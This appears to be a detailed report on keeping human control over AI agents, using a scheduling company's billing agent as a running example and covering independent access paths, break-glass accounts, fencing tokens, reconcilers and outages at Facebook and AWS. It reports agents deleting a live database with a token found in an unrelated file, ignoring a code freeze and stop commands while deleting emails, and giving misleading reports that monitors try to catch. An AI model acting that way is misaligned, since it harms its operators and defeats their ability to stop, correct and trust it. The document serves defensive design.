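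Random checks are poor at finding rare errors. If only three of the 24,000 records are wrong, 299 checks will miss all three about 96 percent of the time. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although a misspelt street name costs almost nothing and a wrong price in the largest contract could lose the company a customer. The operator should check every record where a mistake would be expensive, such as the contracts of the 100 largest practices, and use random checks for the rest.

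Deliberate errors are even harder to detect. Suppose an intruder controls the agent and wants to redirect refunds to his own bank account. If the operator always checks the first 299 practices in the alphabet, the intruder will alter a later one. If she samples at random, he can't predict which records she will check, but she may still miss the change if he alters only two or three. She will also miss it if he alters a field she doesn't compare. If he can also change the old database, he can make the two copies match.

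A program can compare all 24,000 records with a snapshot taken before the move, probably in seconds, and find even a single difference. It can also check that the total of unpaid invoices is the same before and after. The snapshot must be out of the agent's reach, and someone other than the agent should write the comparison, or the operator will again be relying on the agent's account. The program can't determine whether a difference is a mistake. If the agent merged two records because a practice had changed owners, a person has to judge whether the merge was right, and she can do this by checking a sample of the merged records.

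### Access without understanding

A person can have permission to read everything and still not understand what she sees. For example, the operator might open the customer table and find a column called "r2", which the agent added in March and filled with numbers from 0 to 7. She can read the values, but she can't tell from them which practices the agent will charge on 1 May. SaaStr describes a similar difficulty with software written by AI.

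The amount of material adds to the problem. Mitchell and colleagues list what an overseer would have to follow while an agent works, including its written reasoning, choice of tools, changing plans and exchanges with other programs. Agents produce this material faster than people can review it, and in practice a person may be unable to find out even something as simple as why the agent chose one tool over another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe agents' logs as large, repetitive and loosely structured.

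This seriously limits direct inspection, but it affects some tasks much more than others. The operator didn't need to understand how the agent works to see that 1,174 charges are fewer than 1,200. She can also find and refund a double charge without knowing what "r2" means. She does need to know what it means before she changes the billing rules or predicts the next run, and for that she needs records that someone has made readable.

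Another program can sift the records. The judge that Zhang and colleagues built first extracts the agent's claims and the relevant observations, links each one to its place in the record, and then decides whether the evidence contradicts the claims. Their agents took 16 turns per task on average, so a link to the right turn saves a person a lot of reading. But the judge is also an AI model. It reached no clear verdict on 13 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, and when the judge's model worked as an agent, 16 percent of its judged runs contained misleading reports. The links therefore matter more than the verdict, because a person can use them to check it.

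Zhang and colleagues also tried to use a model's internal activity to detect false reports. They replayed the agents' transcripts through a second model and trained a simple classifier on that model's activations. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of harmless turns, the classifier caught 57 percent of the runs that contained false claims. If false alarms were independent from turn to turn, an honest run of 16 turns would have a 28 percent chance of setting off at least one. The classifier could help the operator choose which runs to read first, but it would miss too many to let her skip the rest.

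The other approach is to give the agent a simpler way of working. Zhu and Cai argue that a narrow coding agent, with tests and a list of the exact lines it changed, may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that clicks through an account. They also favour typed interfaces, in which each command has a name and a fixed set of arguments. The receiving service can check each command before running it and record it in a form that people can read. Zhu and Cai base this judgment on their literature review and do not measure how much checking time it saves people.

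The software company could apply the idea by replacing the agent's access to the payment website with three commands: charge a customer, issue a refund, or move a customer to another billing date. Each command would require a customer number and a reason. The agent could no longer invent a column like "r2" to control billing, and the operator could read the whole history of a practice in a few lines. But she would have to handle any case the three commands don't cover. The reasons would still be the agent's own account, but each would be recorded next to an action she could check at the payment company.

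## What must an independent access path consist of?

The logins an operator uses to check and correct the agent's work may fail when the agent's platform fails. An independent access path consists of the accounts, network routes, tools and instructions that let people reach a resource when both the agent and its platform are unavailable. For a machine, it also includes physical controls. All these parts have to work at the same time, because a correct password is useless if the login page is offline.

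A single fault can remove several layers at once, even at a company that has prepared a backup, as happened at Facebook in October 2021.

### The Facebook outage

Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went offline worldwide for more than six hours on 4 October 2021, according to Uptime Institute, which analyses data-centre failures. The next day, Facebook (2021) published an account of the outage, in which AI agents play no part. The company's data centres exchange traffic over a private fibre-optic network called the backbone. During routine maintenance, a command meant only to assess the backbone's capacity instead disconnected all of it. An audit program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

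This caused a second failure. Facebook's smaller facilities run DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. These servers advertise their own location to the rest of the internet, and they withdraw the advertisement if they can't reach the data centres, since that normally means their own connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, they all withdrew their advertisements, so the rest of the internet couldn't find them even though they were still running.

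The engineers then couldn't reach the data centres over the usual network or use many of their tools for investigating outages, which relied on DNS. Facebook's out-of-band network, a separate network for reaching equipment when the main one fails, was also down, and the company didn't explain why. When Communications of the ACM asked about the faulty audit program, a spokesman said Facebook had nothing to add to its post.

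So Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. Security slowed them down, because the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to modify even with physical access. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) adds that employees' digital badges stopped working and locked them out of their offices, which the company's account doesn't mention. Once the engineers could work on the servers, they confirmed the cause and reconnected the backbone. They brought the services back gradually, because a sudden rise of tens of megawatts in power use could have endangered the electrical systems.

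Facebook's engineers had the authority and the skill to make the repair, but they had lost the network and their tools, and only physical access remained. The scheduling company doesn't have physical access either, because it rents its servers and can't send anyone to the cloud provider's data centre.

### Accounts and keys

The operator needs an account to log in and a credential, such as a password or key, to prove the account is hers. Either can come to depend on the agent without anyone noticing.

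The account depends on the agent if the agent manages it. In *Can't login after accidentaly deleting stack containing every resource from root compartment*, an Oracle cloud customer describes grouping all their resources into a "stack", which a program can create or delete as a unit. The customer deleted the stack, expecting to lose only the list of resources. The program destroyed the resources themselves, including the user accounts, and the customer could no longer log in. No AI agent was involved, but an agent told to clean up a test environment could run the same command. The scheduling company can avoid this by keeping human accounts out of any group of resources that the agent can delete.

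Many companies also use single sign-on, in which one service confirms an employee's identity to all the others. If the agent and the operator both log in through that service, a fault in it can lock out both. Panther, which makes a security-monitoring console, therefore requires each customer to keep at least one administrator, who can log in directly with a password if single sign-on fails. ZITADEL, a login provider, tells customers to set up a recovery path that bypasses the normal login page before they change their login settings.

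Credentials are at risk wherever an agent can read them. In 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, ran into a credential that didn't match. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, that would let it do so. It found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token for managing web domains, but it also permitted deletions. The agent erased the live database and its backups, which were on the same volume. The hosting company, Railway, helped restore the data within an hour.

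If the operator stores her emergency password in a file that the agent can read, the agent has it too. A hardware security key solves this because the secret it uses to answer login requests never leaves the device. The agent also needs separate credentials, so that the operator can withdraw them without disabling her own. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a distinct identity for each agent and short-lived credentials limited to the task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

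### The agent must not be able to remove or change human access

The most important rule about permissions is that the agent can neither remove nor change human access. Let H be the set of everything that human access depends on, and let W be everything the agent can change, either directly or by first giving itself more rights. The rule is

W ∩ H = ∅

so the two sets have nothing in common.

At the company, H includes the operator's account and role, the phone number and mailbox that receive password resets, and the policies that control who may log in. It also includes the contract with the cloud provider, because cancelling it could delete everything else.

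W can also be larger than it looks. Suppose the agent has no right to delete the operator's account but can change group membership. It can add itself to the administrators' group and then delete the account. Anyone checking the rule has to follow such chains to the end.

The resource itself has to enforce the rule. Replit's agent ignored a code freeze that was only an instruction, and the NCSC warns against relying solely on safeguards in the model or the agent's framework. Even a provider's built-in protection may cover only some of the ways to remove an account. Microsoft prevents anyone from deleting the last account with full administrator rights in Entra ID, its service for managing company logins. But if a company creates its accounts on its own servers and copies them to Entra, someone can still delete or disable that account on those servers, and so could an agent that runs them.

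In tests, some models have interfered with instructions to stop, so the path must not need the agent's cooperation at any point. Ordinary malfunctions alone would justify this design. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, despite her commands. Her repeated attempts to stop it remotely failed, and she had to intervene physically. If the mailbox provider lets owners withdraw an agent's access from any device, they can stop the deletions even when the agent ignores them.

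For the same reason, asking the agent to repair human access is risky. In *Critical Bug Report*, a developer describes using a coding agent to investigate a problem with administrator access and then finding the database empty. According to the agent, it had accidentally deleted the data while trying to reset the administrator's password.

A drawback of the rule is that if a thief steals an administrator's key at night, the agent can raise an alarm but can't lock the account. A person also has to close the account of any administrator who leaves, though that will be rare at a company with nine employees. The agent can still create and close accounts that play no part in human control.

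### Break-glass accounts

An organisation can lose all its everyday administrator accounts at once, even if it has several. In *All Global Administrator accounts locked by Microsoft Identity Protection*, a user at an educational institution reports that Microsoft's automatic protection locked every top administrator's account after suspicious sign-in attempts.

A break-glass account is an account with high privileges that people keep sealed until an emergency. Every use raises an alarm, and someone reviews it afterwards. Microsoft's Entra ID documentation describes how to set one up.

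Microsoft recommends at least two of these accounts, both with the Global Administrator role. They should exist only in the cloud, so that they still work when the company's own login servers are down. The role should also be permanently active. Entra can instead make administrator rights "eligible", so that a person has to activate them first and may need a colleague's approval. If approval is required, every administrator is only eligible and the company has named no approvers, approval falls to the active administrators. Since there are none, nobody can activate their rights.

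Entra's Conditional Access policies add conditions to a sign-in, such as the use of an approved laptop. Microsoft tells customers to put the emergency accounts in a separate group and exempt it from every policy that blocks or restricts sign-in. Otherwise, an operator might be unable to log in during a fire because her approved laptop is in the building. Each exempt account still needs a digital certificate or a passkey on a hardware key, not just a password. This method should differ from the one administrators use every day, so that if they normally confirm logins with a phone app and the app fails, they can still use the emergency accounts.

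The keys belong in fireproof safes in separate, secure places, where several authorised people can get them. Access shouldn't depend on one employee or that employee's phone. Microsoft also allows individual emergency accounts, which make it easier to tell who did what. Credentials shouldn't expire, and automatic clean-up shouldn't remove them for lack of use. An agent that deletes dormant accounts could easily delete an emergency account by mistake, since emergency accounts are meant to be dormant.

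The alarm is a program that regularly searches the sign-in log for the emergency accounts' identification numbers. If it finds a sign-in, it notifies other administrators, for example by email or text message. A review team then decides whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and checks what the person did. The customer sets how often the search runs. If it runs hourly, a thief could use an account for most of an hour before anyone knew.

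AI agents create further risks that Microsoft's instructions don't discuss. An agent with the Global Administrator role could delete both emergency accounts. An agent that manages groups could remove the accounts from the exempt group, and one that manages monitoring could switch off the alarm. The role, the group and the alarm therefore belong in H.

Two accounts of the same kind can still share a weakness. Merill (2025), in *Service Principal as a ‘Plan B’ emergency access break-glass account*, proposes using a "service principal", a login for a program rather than a person, as the backup. A hardware key holds the service principal's secret, and a separate system checks that the monitoring still works. Merill suggests that large customers may need such measures less, and asks whether a company needs break-glass accounts if its chief executive can call Microsoft's chief executive.

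A company with nine employees can't count on that call, and ordinary customer support may not be a good substitute. *Lost all admin access to tenant* describes a customer of the login provider Auth0 who accidentally removed every administrator. The support centre required the login the customer had lost, and an automated email sent the customer back to the support centre. ZITADEL, another login provider, has a procedure for such cases, but the company may refuse a request if it can't verify the customer's information, and the procedure excludes customers who run the software on their own servers.

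### Networks, tools and instructions

An operator with a working account still has to reach the resource. If her connection to a database runs through a gateway on the agent's platform, she loses access when the platform fails. She can also cut herself off during a takeover. The NCSC advises organisations to be able to halt an agent at once, if necessary by restricting its network access, and if she shares the agent's connection, blocking it blocks her too.

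She therefore needs a second route, such as the cloud provider's own website over a mobile network. Similarly, if an emergency login relies on a device, Microsoft recommends giving that device two network paths that don't share a failure mode, such as the building's wireless network and a mobile provider. The NCSC also recommends running the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the AI model separately where possible, so that a fault or break-in is less likely to spread.

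The tools need the same care. Facebook's parent company, Meta, later avoided another major outage because its engineers had a repair tool that worked without the broken system. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar et al., 2026) describes a scheduler that starts and stops programs across a group of servers. The scheduler kept essential data in a storage service that it had mistakenly come to manage. A faulty update made the scheduler stop running programs, including the storage service, and the scheduler then broke down.

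The engineers couldn't reverse the update normally, because they needed the scheduler to do it. Instead they used Belljar, a set of tools that can start programs without a scheduler, to start a copy of the scheduler with the faulty code disabled. That copy restarted everything else. Only one data centre had failed, and they had already redirected its users, so most people noticed only a short outage.

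Lopreiato and colleagues call the original mistake a "dependency inversion", because a basic system had come to rely on something that relied on it. The scheduling company would make the same mistake if it wrote an emergency billing program that looked up each practice's price in the agent's memory. The program would pass every test run while the agent was up, then fail when the agent went down. The program should read the prices from the database or from a recent copy.

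Emergency logins can still partly depend on the service that failed. Commvault's *Recovering access using the break-glass account* describes an account for its backup software that works when a customer's outside login service fails. After the first login, the account accepts a one-time code from an authenticator app or by email. If the company's mailboxes use the failed login service, users can't read the emailed code and need the app.

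Even instructions written by people can depend on the agent if operators get them through it. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon's shopping website had several outages in one week, and that Amazon said only one directly involved AI tools. Amazon blamed that outage on an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If the engineer had read the wiki directly, they might have noticed how old the page was, though its content would still have been outdated.

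The company's runbook, its written steps for doing the work by hand, should therefore be readable without the agent or the login service. It needs to list the address of each login page, the location of the keys, the order of the steps, and exceptions such as the night run for 60 practices. A later section covers how to store and test the runbook.

### Physical controls

A machine needs a control that works without the agent's electronics, such as a hand switch with its own wiring and no digital module. Such a control can also depend on electricity, which is easy to overlook. If a power cut stops a motor-driven valve halfway, a worker can still close it if it has a handwheel.

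The worker also has to be able to get to the handwheel. If the agent runs the building's door locks, or the locks use the same network as the agent, a fault could keep people out of the room. A mechanical key solves this. Likewise, the software company should make sure the safe containing its emergency key isn't behind a door that opens only when the network is up.

### How much does a shared fault matter?

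Suppose the agent's platform is down 1 percent of the time and the manual path 2 percent. If they fail independently, both are down at once 0.02 percent of the time (0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002), or less than two hours a year.

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables both the normal means of control and its backup. PocketOS lost its data and its backups together for this reason. Now suppose that a tenth of the platform's downtime comes from faults that also disable the manual path. Let a be the share of time the platform is down, m the share of time the manual path is down for reasons of its own, and s the part of the platform's downtime that comes from shared faults. Then

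both down = a × (s + (1 − s) × m) = 0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.00118

or about 0.12 percent, which is six times as much as before.

The table compares several ways to reduce this figure. The inputs are invented, but they show which improvements help most.

| Arrangement | Both the agent's platform and all manual paths down | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| No shared faults | 0.020% | 1.8 hours |
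| A tenth of platform downtime also disables the manual path | 0.118% | 10.3 hours |
| Same, but the manual path's own downtime falls from 2% to 1% | 0.109% | 9.5 hours |
| Same as the second row, but shared faults fall from a tenth to a twentieth | 0.069% | 6.0 hours |
| Same as the second row, plus another manual path that the same faults disable | 0.100% | 8.8 hours |
| Same as the second row, plus another manual path that fails independently | 0.002% | 12 minutes |

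Halving the manual path's own downtime saves less than an hour a year, while halving the shared faults saves more than four hours. Another login helps little if the same faults disable it. This supports Microsoft's advice to use a different login method for emergencies, and Merill's proposal for a different kind of account.

The calculation covers only the hours when the platform is down. The operator also needs the access path when the agent is running but charging customers twice, and an error by the agent might also have damaged the path.

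A small company will have too few failures to measure s. It can instead list what each layer of the path depends on and mark everything that the agent's platform also depends on. Meta builds software to track such dependencies, but for a company of nine employees a sheet of paper may be enough. If the agent and the database run in the same cloud account, for example, a fault in that account could disable both and block the operator's access to the database, even if she has several logins. The payment company is a separate business, so she could still charge cards through its website. To know whom to charge and how much, she would need a recent copy of the customer list stored outside that account.

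## How does a person take control without colliding with the agent, and give it back?

The operator can use her own login at the payment company and a recent copy of the customer list to charge cards while the agent's platform is down. But the agent will often still be running when she steps in, and both may then charge the same dental practice. She has to keep the agent out of the billing account while she works on it, and the agent has to find out what she did before it resumes.

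### The order of a takeover

By mid-morning on 1 November, the agent has billed 700 of the 1,200 practices and charged some of them twice. A safe takeover from this point has six steps:

1. Pause new actions. The operator tells the agent to start nothing new, and she pauses the scheduler that would otherwise launch the night run for 60 practices.
2. Withdraw authority. At the payment company, she removes the agent's permission to charge cards.
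3. Deal with actions under way. She looks for charges that the agent has sent but the payment company hasn't finished, and either cancels them or waits for them to go through.
4. Confirm the state. She reads the payment company's list to see who has paid, and how often.
5. Act. She refunds the second charges and bills the 500 remaining practices.
6. Record. She writes down which customers she refunded and charged, in a place where her colleagues and the agent will find it.

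The operator pauses the agent before withdrawing its permission because some jobs have several steps. To move a practice to another billing date, the agent may delete it from one list and then add it to another. If the operator withdraws permission between those steps, the practice is on neither list. A pause gives the agent a chance to finish. But a pause carried out by the agent's own software is only a request, so she shouldn't wait long for it to take effect. An agent that charges a card every two seconds makes 30 more charges in a minute. When harm accumulates that fast, she should withdraw permission at once and repair any half-finished job later.

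She also has to finish the third step before starting the fourth. If she reads the list while five charges are still going through, she will see 500 unpaid practices when there are really 495. She will then bill all 500, so five practices will pay twice.

An action is hardest to deal with when its result is unknown, as when the agent sends a charge and the connection breaks before a reply arrives. Many payment services let a program attach a unique label, called an idempotency key, to each request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the first result instead of charging again. If the agent and the company's emergency billing program both sent the charge with the label "November, customer 318", the practice would pay only once. A person who types a charge into a website usually can't attach such a label, so she has to search for an earlier charge first.

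### Why cancelling a login may not stop the agent

To withdraw the agent's authority, the operator might disable its account at the login service, but this may not work immediately. Many login services issue an access token, a signed digital pass that a resource accepts until it expires without checking with the login service again. Once the operator disables the account, the agent can't get another token, but the one it already has may still work.

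If the token is valid for 60 minutes and the agent acts every 2 seconds, the number of actions that can still follow is up to

60 × 60 / 2 = 1,800

That is enough to charge every practice again and have 600 actions left. A five-minute token would reduce the maximum to 150 actions, but the agent would need a new token 12 times an hour and would soon stop working if the login service went down.

Removing the permission at the resource is faster, provided the resource checks permissions for every command. Some databases check a password only when a program connects, so the operator may also have to close the agent's open connections. Blocking the agent's network access, which the NCSC also advises, makes its tokens useless at every service that would have accepted them. To find out in advance how long its services take to cut off access, the company can have a test account change a dummy record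 every two seconds, withdraw the account's permission, and time how long the changes continue.

An agent may treat even an immediate refusal as a fault to fix. When a credential didn't match, the coding agent at PocketOS searched for another one. The refusal message should therefore state that a person has taken over and that the agent should not retry. The agent may ignore the message, so the company also has to make sure there is no second credential for it to find.

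### Leases and fencing tokens

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, because programs also take over from one another. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Google used a lock to determine which computer was in charge of a task. The Chubby service granted the lock to one computer at a time, and whichever computer held it was in charge.

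A lock that never expired would stay held if its holder crashed, so such systems use leases, which expire unless the holder renews them. By default, Chubby extended a client's lease by 12 seconds at a time. The software company could give its agent a ten-minute lease on billing. To take over, the operator would refuse to renew the lease and let it expire, without needing to reach the agent.

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains, however, that a lease alone isn't safe. A program can freeze while it holds the lease, for example while it cleans up its memory. The lease may expire during the freeze and another program may take over, but the first program resumes without detecting this and writes its change anyway. Such freezes have lasted several minutes, and in an incident at the code-hosting site GitHub, the network delayed messages by about 90 seconds. Checking the lease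 just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the program may freeze between the check and the write.

Chen and colleagues point out that when an AI agent works through a screen, a short delay between its check and its click can make the action fail, because the screen may have changed in the meantime. A person working in the same window makes such changes more likely.

Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time the lock service grants the lock. The agent holds token 33. When the operator takes over, she receives token 34, and she sends it with each change she makes. The resource remembers the highest number it has seen, m, and accepts a change with token t only if

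t ≥ m

After her first change, m is 34. If a change the agent sent earlier now arrives with token 33, the resource rejects it. This works even if the agent hasn't noticed that it has lost control, and it doesn't require anyone to know how long the message was in transit.

Until the operator's first command arrives, the highest token the resource has received is 33, so it will still accept a late change from the agent. The agent could therefore alter a record just after she has read it. To prevent this, she should send a harmless command with token 34 before she confirms the state.

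Fencing requires little code if the company controls the resource. Burrows describes adding it to an existing file server. The program in charge acquires the lock and sends the count with every write, and the server rejects any write with a count lower than the current one. For servers that couldn't check the count, Chubby could keep a lock unavailable for up to a minute after its holder failed, so that late messages had time to arrive. Burrows calls this imperfect, and a message delayed by 90 seconds, as happened at GitHub, would still get through.

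Kleppmann's post criticized Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database. Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, defended the method as safe in practice. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, they disagreed about whether checking elapsed time was enough protection, but both accepted that fencing gives stronger guarantees where the resource supports it.

An outside payment company probably won't check the software company's token numbers, so the software company could put a small program, called a gateway, between the agent and the payment company. The gateway would hold the only key the agent can use and refuse any command with an old token. The operator would keep her own login that bypasses the gateway, so she could still work if the gateway broke. But the gateway can't recall a charge it has already forwarded, so she would have to look for those charges on the payment company's list.

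The company can reserve fencing for charges, refunds, deletions and other changes where a collision would do harm. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that avoid duplicate work from locks that prevent damage. If the agent and the operator both send a practice the same reminder, the duplicate is a minor nuisance.

Reading should not require a lock. Chubby's locks didn't stop anyone from opening a locked file, and Burrows says Google chose this partly so that people could reach files for debugging and administration without shutting down applications. The operator should likewise be able to inspect the billing account even while the agent holds the lease.

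### Programs that undo a repair

A takeover can also fail because the operator has shut out the agent but forgotten another program, such as a reconciler. A reconciler keeps comparing a system with its declared settings and undoes any difference, whether it came from an accident or a person's emergency repair.

Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software on groups of servers, contains many reconcilers. If the company declares that four copies of its scheduling software should run and one crashes, Kubernetes starts another. Argo CD adds another layer by comparing what Kubernetes is running with settings files in a shared repository. If the company turns on the "self-heal" option, Argo CD automatically reverses changes that people make by hand.

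Suppose the agent installs a faulty update and dentists can no longer book appointments. The operator restores the previous version directly in Kubernetes, and bookings work again. Argo CD then detects that the running version differs from the one in the file and reinstalls the faulty update. If the operator doesn't know Argo CD is running, she may conclude that the old version was faulty too.

The lasting fix is to change the file in the repository, so that Argo CD enforces the repair instead of undoing it. This may be too slow in an emergency, and it fails if the repository is down or the agent can change the file back.

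She can also pause the reconciler. In Argo CD, she switches off automatic synchronisation for the application, makes her repair, and switches synchronisation back on once the file is correct. Kubernetes can pause the rollout of a new version while it continues to replace crashed copies. A pause is quick, but it leaves every other setting of that application without automatic correction, and someone has to remember to end it. Sometimes another program manages Argo CD's own settings and switches synchronisation back on, so the operator should watch for a few minutes to see whether her pause lasts.

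Giving people ownership of individual settings is more precise. Kubernetes can record which person or program manages each setting. With server-side apply, a program that tries to change a setting someone else manages gets a conflict message instead of overwriting it. Argo CD can ignore particular settings, such as the number of copies. By default it ignores them only when it looks for differences, and a further option is needed to make it ignore them when it applies the file. With these options, the operator could keep eight copies running during a surge in traffic while Argo CD protected everything else. However, a program can still override ownership by forcing its change through a conflict, and many are designed to do so.

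An AI agent can behave like a reconciler without anyone having planned it. The operator once reactivated a practice with an expired card because the practice had promised a bank transfer. If the agent's instructions are to suspend every practice with an expired card, it may suspend this one again the next morning. To prevent this, the company could add a "manual hold" field to each customer record, with a reason and an end date. Only people could change the field, and the database would reject a suspension while the hold was in force. If the hold had no end date, the practice could keep its account for years without paying.

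### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a delayed command from one program at Amazon Web Services (AWS) overwrote a newer command, and the automation couldn't repair the damage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the engineers' account, which involves no AI agents.

Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. Programs find it through DNS, and AWS updates its DNS records automatically. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a plan of which equipment should receive traffic. Three programs called Enactors, which run independently in different zones, then apply the plans. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

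Shortly before midnight Pacific time, one Enactor was applying an old plan unusually slowly. A second Enactor overtook it, applied a much newer plan to every address, and started a clean-up that deletes outdated plans. Just then the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the newer plan with the old one. Its check didn't prevent this because it had run before the newer plan existed. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every numerical address behind DynamoDB's name.

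The automation should have restored the addresses, but the deletion had left the system in an inconsistent state in which none of the three Enactors could apply a new plan. AWS had three so that the others could continue if one failed. If the DNS system had compared plan numbers at every write, as in Kleppmann's scheme, it would have rejected the old plan.

Engineers identified the DNS fault after 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m. they had made temporary fixes, which reconnected some internal services and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the work. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure.

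The repair exposed another problem. The program that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had run out during the outage. Customers' existing servers kept running, but AWS couldn't start new ones on a physical server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew so many leases that each attempt timed out, and it then queued the work again. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They tried several remedies, and at 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which cleared the queue. All the leases were back by 5:28.

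A lease therefore makes a takeover easier but adds another way for the system to fail. If the software company's agent depended on a ten-minute lease and the lease service broke, the agent would stop billing even if it was working properly. The company would need someone who could renew the lease or do the billing by hand.

Later that morning, AWS engineers took over from another automatic system. New servers were coming into service before their network settings had arrived, so working equipment kept failing health checks and the automation took it out of use. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers switched off the automatic removal, and all the healthy equipment returned to service. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., after the underlying problem had gone. AWS also disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide, and said it would fix the fault and add protections before re-enabling them.

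Customers had less control than AWS's engineers. Until 1:25 a.m. many had trouble signing in to the AWS console, the website for managing their servers, and until 2:40 they couldn't open support cases. AWS had designed its support site to bypass the account-checking subsystem if that subsystem failed to respond. But the subsystem responded with invalid answers, and the site blocked legitimate users. A fallback that starts only when the agent stops responding would fail in the same way if the agent kept running and gave wrong answers.

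The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* says the whole outage lasted 15 hours and that Amazon's summary didn't explain why it took so long to resolve. The article also reports The Register's claim that experienced staff had left and taken their knowledge with them. Amazon's account doesn't establish that, but the lack of a procedure for the leases explains part of the delay.

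### The mailbox agent

AWS's engineers could switch off the faulty automation, but Summer Yue, a Meta director, reportedly could not switch off her agent from her phone when it deleted emails from her inbox in February 2026. She had told the agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, to confirm before acting. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this setup had worked well on a test inbox for weeks.

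Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the failure to context compaction. When a long session reaches the limit of how much text a model can take into account, the program compresses the earlier text to make room. Yue's instruction to ask first, the only restraint on the agent, was part of that earlier text, and the compressed version apparently left it out.

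Yue wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini, the computer the agent was running on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer. The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but another compaction could remove that promise too.

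The OECD's entry describes hundreds of deleted emails, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" them. Much of the press coverage comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots.

Killing the processes stopped the agent but left its credentials valid, so it could have reached the mailbox again if the computer had restarted the program. Revoking its access at the email provider would prevent this, and the owner could then check the deleted-items folder and restore what she needs without the agent emptying it at the same time.

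### Takeover controls in browser agents

Several products let a person take over the browser an agent is using. OpenAI built a takeover mode into its first browser agent, released in January 2025. The agent asked the user to take control for steps such as entering a password or payment details, and OpenAI said the agent took no screenshots while the user typed. This protects the user's privacy, but when the agent resumes, it has to work out what the user did from the current page.

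Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Microsoft released in 2025, lets users interrupt the agent at any time. They can give it a new instruction or work in its browser themselves, then let the agent continue. The agent's own software has to carry out the pause.

AgentCore Browser, AWS's browser service for agents, puts the block further from the agent, at its connection to the browser. The agent sends commands over one connection, and a person can watch and click over another. When the person takes control, the service disables the agent's connection until the person gives control back. The agent may keep producing commands, but they won't affect that browser.

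All three designs let a person take over the agent's browser, but the agent may have other ways to reach the resource. If the software company's agent can also send charges directly to the payment company, taking over its browser won't stop those charges.

### Four controls in a chemistry laboratory

The limits of a stop control are easier to see with a laboratory instrument, because a measurement takes several minutes and can't always be abandoned halfway. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent built on Claude Opus 5 choose which of 28 chemical samples an instrument should measure next. The agent could only submit requests, and other software checked each one and operated the instrument.

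People had four controls, and each leaves something running:

| Control | What it blocks | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign approval | A series of measurements that no person has approved | After approval, every measurement within the agreed limits |
| Agent execution switch | The agent's next attempt to register samples or run a single measurement on its own authority | A measurement already on the instrument |
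| Stop | The agent's current turn | A measurement already on the instrument, and the series, unless a person abandons it |
| Emergency stop | All further submissions, and the messages that wake the agent when results arrive | A measurement already on the instrument |

Pressing Stop may not keep the agent stopped, because a background program starts a new agent turn whenever a measurement finishes. Unless the researcher also abandons the series, the result of the running measurement could wake the agent a few minutes later. The emergency stop holds back these wake-up messages until a person releases it. Whoever takes over should also check the instrument's queue, which can hold 20 runs, for jobs the agent submitted earlier.

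During the experiment, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. In one case, the agent tried to run a measurement before the researcher had enabled it. The software returned an explanation, and the agent posted its request in the shared workspace for her to review. The agent's instructions describe a refusal as information it can use to correct itself rather than as an error, which may be why it didn't look for a way around the block.

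Nine of the 12 refusals came from checks inside the agent's own process, on the laboratory server. The other three came from a program on the instrument's computer, and that program would still be in place if the agent's software failed. It later refused another request because a person, without asking the agent, was operating the instrument directly in the manufacturer's software. This is a single case, but a takeover needs to keep the agent out in this way.

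The researchers never used Stop or the emergency stop while the physical instrument was running, so the experiment provides no evidence that either works in practice. The interface also had no way to amend an approved series. Twenty minutes after approving a limit of 20 measurements, the researcher wanted 30, and the new limit went straight into the database record, outside the approval procedure. People who need to override a limit will probably find a way, so the designers should provide one that checks and records the change.

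### Bumpless transfer

Industrial controllers have to handle hand-back every time a worker switches a valve from manual to automatic. Engineers call the switch a bumpless transfer when it causes no sudden jump.

Consider a controller that heats a water tank by opening a steam valve. It calculates the opening, in percent, as

output = 2 × error + stored term

The error is the target temperature minus the measured temperature. The stored term builds up from past errors and keeps the valve partly open even when the temperature is at the target. If the water is 1 degree too cold and the stored term is 38, the controller opens the valve to 2 × 1 + 38 = 40 percent.

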